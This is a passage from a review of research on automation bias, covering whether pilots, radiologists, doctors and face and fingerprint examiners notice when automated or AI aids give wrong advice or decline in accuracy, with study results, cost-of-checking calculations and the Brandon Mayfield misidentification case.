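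Most reviewers have other work to do besides watching for a decline. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested a chatbot that tries to detect when a user trusts it too much. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden observer sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse, for example by adding the kinds of flaws the participant had said were important. The system estimated each person's trust on a 0 to 1 scale, based on whether they accepted the answers and how they rated them. The estimate did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the observer made the answers worse. On average, it rose slightly among financial non-experts and fell slightly among hiring experts.

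In one legal session, the participant's recorded trust score was 0.88 when the observer introduced a second flaw, and it fell to 0.65 after the participant read and rated the answer. Trust also fell after three of nine corrected answers, perhaps because the correction revealed a mistake that the user had missed.

The prototype is weak evidence about users, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Acceptance made up about 85% of the trust estimate, so the estimate would barely have changed if a user became suspicious but still accepted the answer. The observer decided what counted as a degradation and how serious it was, and nobody checked those judgements against an independent measure of quality. The screen also showed the system's own trustworthiness score, which fell when the observer recorded a flaw, so the degradation was not quiet. Any user who ignored the flaws also ignored the falling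 score. When the system classified users as trusting it too much, it displayed a standing warning to verify the output carefully. When this warning appeared alone, the trust estimate did not change in 21 of 26 cases.

### Lower trust, same reliance

In several of these experiments, people's reported trust did not match how much they relied on the tool. Peters and Scharlau's participants went back to using the advice while still reporting less trust in it. At Dalhousie, people whose aid improved became more accurate as it did, so they must have followed it at least some of the time, yet their trust in it kept falling. Hutchinson and colleagues' students did not always accept the aid's advice in line with their estimates of its reliability. The students whom Jones and colleagues paired with an adviser that was always wrong rated it as unreliable but mostly followed it.

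Trust and reliance are loosely related. Among Peters and Scharlau's participants, the correlation between a person's average trust and how often they followed the advice was 0.37, so differences in trust accounted for about 14% (0.37²) of the variation in reliance. The relationship is loose partly because a single question measures trust crudely and people use rating scales differently.

There is also a good reason for the gap between trust and reliance. Trust can decline gradually, but whether a person should follow a tool depends on how its accuracy compares with her own, so the best level of reliance may stay constant and then change all at once. Peters and Scharlau's typical participant was right about 68% of the time alone. When the advice's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, it was still better than her own judgement, so if she could not tell which answers were wrong, she should have trusted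 it less but followed it just as often. She should have stopped following it only when its accuracy fell to 60%.

A reviewer who notices that the tool is getting worse may behave just like one who doesn't, until the tool becomes less accurate than the reviewers themselves. By then, the reviewer who hasn't noticed is passing on errors she would not have made alone. A survey of their trust might distinguish the two reviewers earlier, but it could also mislead a manager into thinking that wary reviewers were rejecting more of the tool's mistakes.

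Peters and Scharlau's 45% figure covers the whole session, combining errors from when the tool was rarely wrong with errors from when it was often wrong. It therefore can't show whether participants became less likely to follow wrong advice as the tool got worse. To find that out, researchers would have to count how often people followed wrong advice before, during and after a decline.

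## Why do trained professionals accept wrong advice from automation?

The experiments on falling accuracy mostly tested students and other volunteers with no professional training in the task. Pilots and doctors know their work far better and can often check an aid against their instruments or scans, but they also follow wrong advice. Research on why they do this began in simulated cockpits and later spread to hospitals.

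### Simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated routine for detecting malfunctions. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When supervising the routine was their only task, people were very good at noticing its failures, whether or not its reliability changed.

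A tool that has worked steadily for months resembles the constant routine, so reviewers may be paying the least attention when it starts to get worse. The experiment did not test this directly, because the constant routine never got worse.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured what people would have noticed without an aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

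| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling them its true accuracy might therefore have made them check even less.

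The aid improved the students' overall results because its small benefit on many events outweighed its larger harm on a few. Each event it handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong removed about 0.52. The aid mishandled 12% of events. If that share had risen above about 20% and the students had kept the same habits, they would have done better without it.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots similar opportunities for error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that the feeling causes the checking. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore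 sincerely report seeing confirming evidence that did not exist.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed AI some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

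| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so it overstates the harm from wrong advice if correct suggestions improved the ratings in the first column.

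In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool's mistakes were real, but the researchers had chosen the cases to include many of them. With the tool, the median reader caught 39% of the cancers it missed, compared with 71% when reading alone. Readers did better with the tool when it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of those cases instead of 21%.

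Both changes mean that readers sent fewer women for further tests, so some of the extra misses may have come from a general reluctance to do so in the second round. The tool's scores may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the tool marked three areas with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that scan when working alone, but only two did with the tool.

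Pesapane and colleagues (2026) secretly introduced errors into an AI's advice by moving 30% of its ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When six radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36% of cases, ranging from 30% for the most experienced pair to 42% for the least experienced. When they judged the scan first, they abandoned a correct answer in 34% of cases after seeing the altered rating. Errors halved when the radiologists used heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, but they always used these maps last, on their third reading of the same scans. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

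Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

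If all the harm came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so those who did may have lost more. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without any advice, because the other group had perfect advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation, but doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39% where it was hidden. Doctors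 would therefore have made many of these mistakes anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

These were all simulations, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who had not. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the result is only weak evidence of how doctors would respond to wrong advice.

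### Attention, authority and rare errors

Limited attention explains the 1993 experiment well, because people had trouble noticing failures only when they had other tasks. It also fits *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study of 17 military aviators. The aviators were more likely to accept prompts to use automation when their workload was higher, while their stated trust did not predict how much they used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

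But Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had only one task and still followed wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites other studies that found automation bias in people with a single task, and more of it when the advice was more complex to verify. A mammogram is harder to check than a gauge with a red zone, because a radiologist can look at it carefully and remain unsure. In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it on scans with cancers the AI missed. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why they caught so many fewer cancers with the tool. They may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them, though an average over a whole scan can't show whether anyone looked at the right spot.

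Professionals might instead be deferring to AI as an authority. Gaube and colleagues tested this by giving doctors advice written by people and labelling some of it as AI-generated. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that wrong advice reduced the doctors' accuracy whatever the label. Wrong advice can therefore mislead doctors without the prestige of AI, although they may defer to any source that seems competent.

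*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, provides some evidence of deference. In 19% of the cases where residents had classified a scan correctly despite a wrong risk estimate from a language model, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. Looking at the scans more carefully would not have helped in these cases. Some residents may have assumed that the estimate reflected information they didn't have.

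People may also overlook errors because errors are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, as saying that readers miss more cases of a disease when it is less common. A reviewer checking a reliable tool also seldom finds what she is looking for. Rarity can't be the main cause in the medical experiments, where researchers often made 30% to 50% of the advice wrong on purpose. It may matter more in hospitals, where tools usually err less often. If so, reviewers would get better at spotting errors as a tool got worse, which would partly offset the decline, but they would first have to recognise some of those errors.

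### When it makes sense not to check

Accepting advice unchecked can also be reasonable. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its answer in 79% of those. Their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they accepted it, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 mistakes after seeing the AI's advice and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

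Whether a reviewer should check a tool depends on the costs. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, a check takes time k and catches a share s of the errors, and each error she accepts costs L. Checking is worthwhile when

e × s × L > k, or equivalently e > k / (s × L)

If a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each accepted error takes 100 minutes to put right, she should check once the tool is wrong in more than 5 / (0.8 × 100) = 6.25% of cases. Her total cost per 100 cases is then:

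| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accept everything | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 minutes | 540 minutes |
| 10% | 1,000 minutes | 700 minutes |

When the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, accepting everything saves her 340 minutes compared with checking. If the error rate rises to 10% and she still accepts everything, she loses 300 minutes, and she is unlikely to notice the change because she no longer checks. The calculation assumes she never rejects a correct output. If checking sometimes led her to do so, as it often did with the ear images, the tool would have to be wrong more often before checking was worthwhile.

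Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose time is counted. A detective might spend only 10 minutes dealing with a wrong face match after prosecutors drop the case. If he counts only his own time, he should check only if more than 62.5% of matches are wrong. But Angela Lipps spent at least five months in jail. If every wrong match he accepted led to five months in jail, and each minute there counted the same as a minute of his work, he should check even if only one match in 35,000 was wrong. Pilots who felt accountable checked more, perhaps partly because they treated the consequences of an error as their own.

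Skitka's students could check the reliable gauges at a glance. They also had little to lose by being wrong, since they were taking part for course credit. Doctors in simulations don't put patients at risk either, so experiments may overstate how often professionals skip checks when the stakes are high.

If people follow a tool only because they expect it to be right, they should stop once they have evidence that it isn't. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors such evidence. In their first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient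 had recovered.

The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. The labels looked right because the doctors had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. With recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 20% without it, about 65% of that group would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others. A doctor could discover that the labels were meaningless only by comparing patients who had received the same treatment.

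This can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to follow the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease or the drug and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. But their ratings should have reflected the recoveries they saw. Feedback worked better for Jones and colleagues' students, who learned directly which answer was right. The doctors saw only how each patient fared and had to infer from many patients that the labels were wrong.

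### Why some people abandon a good tool

People can also react too strongly to a tool's mistakes. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion, a term researchers now also use for a more general distrust of algorithms. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the topic, people overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

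In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people overriding correct advice is now the bigger problem. When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The article suggests this happens because people want to feel useful and underestimate the AI. But Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a low opinion of a tool does not always lead people to override it.

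Whether people keep following a tool seems to depend mainly on whether they can see its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare each forecast with the actual outcome. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots followed a traffic alert less often as it gave more false alarms, which a pilot can recognise when there is no aircraft on a conflicting course. A missed cancer is harder to notice because the AI gives the reader nothing to examine. With the tool, Taib and colleagues' readers correctly cleared more of its false alarms than they had alone, but caught far fewer of the cancers it missed.

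Some people can also spot an error that others miss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The AI sometimes marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study can't show that experts are immune to wrong AI advice, and the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were swayed by it.

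Confidence in one's own judgement also matters. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that people tend to side with automation when they trust it more than themselves. This may help explain why *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a result that conflicts with an earlier one it discusses. In its experiment, a group of mostly nurses judged short primary-care cases and accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. In the earlier study, published in 2025 by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classified skin images and relied on AI very little. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, while some of the nurses may have had no easy way to verify the advice.

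A decline in accuracy can therefore lead to opposite mistakes, depending on which errors become more common. Hospital staff may start to ignore a tool that raises obvious false alarms, even when it is right. If the tool begins to miss cancers instead, staff see more scans without warnings and may take this as reassurance. Similarly, an analyst will probably lose confidence in face search software that returns people who look nothing like the suspect, but she has no such sign of error when the wrong candidates are close lookalikes.

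## Do face and fingerprint examiners catch the computer's mistakes?

Reviewing a face search means comparing photographs of strangers, which most people do badly. They match familiar faces well, but *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that they get 10% to 30% of pairs wrong on standard tests with unfamiliar faces. In many experiments, people have judged such pairs with help from software that sometimes makes mistakes. Most of these experiments tested how people respond to single errors rather than to a decline in the software's accuracy, and most used untrained volunteers.

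### What a label does to a comparison

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 343 volunteers judge twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Half of the volunteers who saw labels got the opposite label for each pair from the other half, so the labels were right half the time and the best policy was to ignore them.

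| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels did not measurably change how well volunteers told faces apart, as the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. The labels did change c, the cut-off for calling two faces a match, so a volunteer who read "same person" accepted a weaker likeness.

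The labels did not lower d′, which is evidence against Fysh and Bindemann's 2018 suggestion that such labels mislead people by drawing their attention away from the faces. The volunteers seem to have looked at the faces as carefully as before but judged them by a different standard, which is closer to automation bias than to complacency. The effect was modest. It was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Howard and colleagues did not vary how often the labels were right, so their experiment can't show whether people would follow less accurate labels less often.

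Labels that are usually right help people match faces. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five online experiments in which people judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 pairs with a computer's answer shown below the faces. The answers came from a real neural network. Because the network had made no mistakes on these photographs, the researchers reversed its answer on some pairs, usually those where its similarity score was closest to the threshold.

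In the first experiment, the software was right on 97.6% of pairs, and participants knew this. With its help, their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. They would have scored 97.6% by copying it, so they must have overruled many correct answers. They also accepted some wrong ones. On pairs the software got wrong, people did worse than without help, by about 5 percentage points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 when they showed different people. These last figures come from only four pairs.

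People were more likely to misjudge even easy pairs when the software got them wrong, though the harm was smaller than on hard pairs. Being unable to judge the pairs themselves therefore doesn't fully explain why people missed the software's errors. Carragher and Hancock gave one group software that erred only on easy pairs, which 89% to 99% of people judge correctly when alone. If participants had corrected these errors at the usual rate and copied everything else, they would have scored over 99%. They scored 83%, the same as a group whose software erred on the hardest pairs.

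### Do people follow a less accurate machine less?

In another of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, one group used software that was right on 93% of pairs and another used software that was right on 55%. The researchers told both groups only that the software would be right on "most" pairs. People's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% with the more accurate software. It fell from 76% to 75% with the less accurate software, and by about as much in a group without any software.

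A short formula shows what this implies about reliance. Suppose a person is right in a share *a* of cases alone, the software is right in a share *b*, and she switches to its answer in a share *w* of their disagreements. She gains whenever the software is right and she is wrong, and loses in the opposite case. The difference between those two shares is always b − a, even if their errors overlap, so her final accuracy is

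a + w(b − a)

The group with good software switched to the software's answer at an estimated rate (w) of about 37%. If the group with bad software had switched as often, its accuracy would have dropped from 76% to 68%. Its accuracy barely dropped, so this group followed the software less often.

They may have managed this by learning that the software was unreliable and discounting everything it produced, or by rejecting the particular answers that looked wrong. Software that errs on 38 of 84 pairs makes plenty of mistakes that people can see. The formula assumes that people switch equally often whether the software is right or wrong, and total scores can't separate the two explanations. The bad software was also unreliable from the first pair, so nobody in this experiment had earlier good experience with it that might have led them to trust it. The researchers told other groups the exact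 accuracy, and those groups did about the same.

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, came closer to quiet degradation. They recruited 320 people online, who each judged 30 pairs from either an easier or a harder set. Those with a tool answered first, then saw its suggestion and could change their minds. For some groups, the suggestions were right 95% of the time throughout, and for others only 5%. The last column applies the formula above to the published scores:

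| Pairs and accuracy of suggestions | Accuracy before seeing them | Accuracy after | Estimated share of disagreements in which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 95% | 71% | 80% | 38% |
| Easier, 5% | 64% | 61% | 5% |
| Harder, 95% | 58% | 65% | 19% |
| Harder, 5% | 54% | 38% | 33% |

People almost ignored the tool that was nearly always wrong when the pairs were easier, but they seem to have followed it at least as much as the good one when the pairs were harder. With 20 people in each group, the estimates are rough, and the gap between 19% and 33% could be due to chance. But a survey afterwards fits the same pattern. People with easier pairs found the accurate tool more useful than the inaccurate ones, while people with harder pairs found them all about equally useful.

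The difference probably lies in how much people could learn from the tool's agreement with them. By the formula given earlier, if a tool's accuracy drops from b₁ to b₂, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, their rate of agreement drops by

(2a − 1)(b₁ − b₂)

The first factor was about 0.36 on the easier pairs and 0.12 on the harder ones, so agreement would drop three times as much on the easier pairs. The formula also helps interpret an experiment in Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*. Ng gave 68 people 40 difficult pairs, with software that was always right for one group and wrong on 30% of the pairs for the other. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably.

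| Accuracy of the two tools | People's accuracy alone | Pairs judged | Fewer agreements with the worse tool | Did people respond to the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% and 55% | 75% | 84 | 16 | Apparently |
| 95% and 5%, easier pairs | 68% | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| 95% and 5%, harder pairs | 56% | 30 | 3 | No |
| 100% and 70% | 65% | 40 | 4 | No |

People responded only when the evidence was strong. In the studies in the table's first and last rows, the researchers placed the software's errors on pairs that had given a real algorithm trouble. Some of those pairs are hard for people too, so participants probably had less evidence than the table suggests. Ng's participants also made little use of the software. Those with the perfect version scored about 65%, no better than people without the software.

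Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested a tool that got worse. For some groups, its suggestions were about 95% right for the first ten pairs, 50% for the next ten and 5% for the last ten. Half of these groups received a notice whenever the tool changed ("Next, you will receive suggestions from machine B"), but were not told whether the new one was better or worse. On the easier pairs, accuracy fell from the 71% people had achieved alone to 67% in the groups without notices, and from 70% to 69% in the groups with them.

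The researchers conclude that early success led people to keep relying on the failing tool, and that a simple notice prevented this. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two groups differ by only 3 percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test. On the harder pairs, neither group's accuracy changed by more than a point. People without notices also can't have relied on the tool blindly. If they had switched to the tool's answer in 38% of disagreements throughout, as people did with the steadily accurate tool, their accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points instead of 4. The study's tool also went from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong in ten minutes, which few real tools do.

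### Trust, hurry and doubt

In Carragher and colleagues' study of trust, 160 participants used software that they knew was right 95% of the time. Beforehand, 130 said they trusted it to help. These people improved more with its help than the other 30 did, but caught fewer of its errors. Each participant saw the software misjudge two pairs. Without its answers, both groups judged such pairs correctly about 78% of the time. When shown its wrong answers, those who distrusted the software were right 67% of the time and those who trusted it 53%.

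Trust also rose slightly with use, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, although participants never learned the right answers for the pairs they judged. Of the 30 who had distrusted the software, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. Long use of accurate software might therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its errors when it starts to fail. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared trusting people with distrustful ones and didn't track how individuals changed as their trust grew. It also didn't test less accurate software.

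Fifteen people scored 100% with the software's help, accepting all its correct answers and rejecting both wrong ones. They had been better than average at matching faces on their own. Perfect scores are partly luck when there are only two errors to catch, but the result suggests that skill helps people decide when to follow the software.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair vanished, participants said whether the faces matched, saw the software's answer and could change their own. They knew the software was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%. They changed their answer in 18% of the two-second trials and 15% of the ten-second ones, so time pressure made them rely on the software a little more.

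Haste may also have made them accept more of the software's errors. When the software was wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and 31% after a ten-second one. But the software made only two errors at each speed, so the difference could be chance. This software also had only one level of accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people in a hurry would notice a worse tool.

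How sure people felt mattered more than how long they had looked. Those who said they were guessing switched to the software's answer in 30% of trials where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. Those who felt certain switched in 7% of trials, whether it was right or wrong. If a police force began to submit blurrier pictures, its analysts would feel less sure and would probably follow the software more, just as it became less accurate. An overseer is supposed to follow the software less as it gets worse, though following it more could still be sensible if it remained more accurate than the analysts.

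### Passport officers and specialist examiners

People who compare faces for a living might do better. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested Australian Passport Office staff on the task they do at work. When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name, which would suggest fraud. In the test, staff saw an applicant's photograph and a list of the eight most similar faces from a database of over a million. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Staff had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched.

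| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained people, and officers with decades of service did no better than recent recruits. Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud.

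Part of the difficulty comes from the software, which picks the closest lookalikes from a huge database. White and colleagues found that people made more errors on its lists than in an earlier experiment with similar faces chosen by hand. The photographs were also taken up to ten years apart. The task is probably even harder in real work, because only about one application in several hundred is fraudulent and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

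When the applicant was on the list, the specialists missed him as often as the others did, but they were about 20 percentage points less likely to pick a stranger. They were also better at recognising when the right person was not on the list. In police work, picking the wrong person can lead to a wrongful arrest. The size of the specialists' advantage is uncertain because there were only seven of them. Its cause is also uncertain. They had more training, spent more of their day on faces and could discuss cases with colleagues, but they may also have chosen the job because they were already good at it. White and colleagues did not vary the quality of the software's lists, so the test does not show who would notice if the lists got worse.

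Ng tested 28 professionals (17 facial examiners, plus facial reviewers and police investigators) and 28 novices matched to them by age and sex. Participants judged 40 face pairs alone, then saw an AI's label for each, rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 and answered again. Half of the labels were wrong, but participants knew only that the AI's reliability was unknown.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
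|---|---|---|
| Professionals' accuracy | 95% | 72% |
| Novices' accuracy | 88% | 68% |
| Professionals' trust | 55 | 35 |
| Novices' trust | 72 | 52 |

Wrong labels made both professionals and novices less accurate. The professionals were clearly more accurate than the novices when the labels were right, but their smaller lead when the labels were wrong could be due to chance. The professionals changed their answers less often than the novices after seeing the AI's advice.

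Both groups trusted wrong labels about 20 points less than right ones. This gap is more likely to reflect disagreement with the labels than sensitivity to the AI's reliability. Participants had already answered when they rated each label, so a low rating may only mean that the label contradicted them. It doesn't show that they had worked out, over 40 pairs, that the AI was right only half the time. The professionals' lower overall trust suited such a poor tool, but they might have been just as wary of a good one, which Ng did not test.

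### When the pictures are poor

A reviewer can at least see when an image is bad, and in 2015 Norell and colleagues tested whether this makes examiners more careful. Seventeen forensic experts and 50 students compared 30 pairs of pictures, each made up of a good studio photograph and a surveillance image of high, medium or low quality. They rated how strongly each pair supported the conclusion that the pictures showed the same person or different people. Only the experts gave more cautious ratings when the images were worse.

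The experts needed this caution. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that their accuracy in the same experiment fell from between 94% and 99% on the best images to between 45% and 54% on the worst. Their training could not make up for the detail missing from poor images, but it apparently helped them recognise that it was missing.

Untrained people are much worse at recognising when a picture is too poor to judge. Merino and colleagues had 100 of them compare good photographs with shrunken ones, measuring face size by the number of pixels between the pupils. Guidance for face-recognition software recommends 64 to 128 pixels. At 10 pixels, people were right 50.7% of the time and reported 77% confidence. At 5 pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time and reported 71% confidence. If a police force's pictures got steadily smaller, such reviewers would keep forwarding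 matches almost as confidently as before.

Professionals sometimes use a picture they know is bad. According to court documents from Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, summarised by Merino and colleagues, the state police analyst judged the still from the shop's camera to be poor but submitted it anyway. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. A search that had found the thief would probably have ranked both photographs highly, so the omission should have raised doubts. The analyst still found several features that Williams and the thief seemed to share and chose him as the lead.

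### Fingerprint lists and the Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer-generated candidate lists much longer than face examiners. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of prints on a list affects the examiner's decision. They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 prints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the matching print appeared.

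The position of the matching print in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong print, it was more often one near the top, and they made this mistake even when the correct print appeared further down.

Examiners who have seen the software usually put the right print at the top of the list for years can reasonably pay more attention to the top. But Dror and colleagues secretly made the ranking worse by moving the matches around, so examiners who kept their old habits relied on it too much. The published findings cover errors at each position in the list, and they don't show whether examiners would have adjusted if the poor rankings had continued for months.

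The best-documented failure of expert review also began with a list of candidate fingerprints. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database with a digital image of the print and got back 20 candidates. An examiner concluded that the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left it. A second examiner and the head of their unit agreed.

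In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory stood by its conclusion, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. An independent expert appointed by the court then examined the prints and agreed with the FBI. At about the same time, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free on 20 May.

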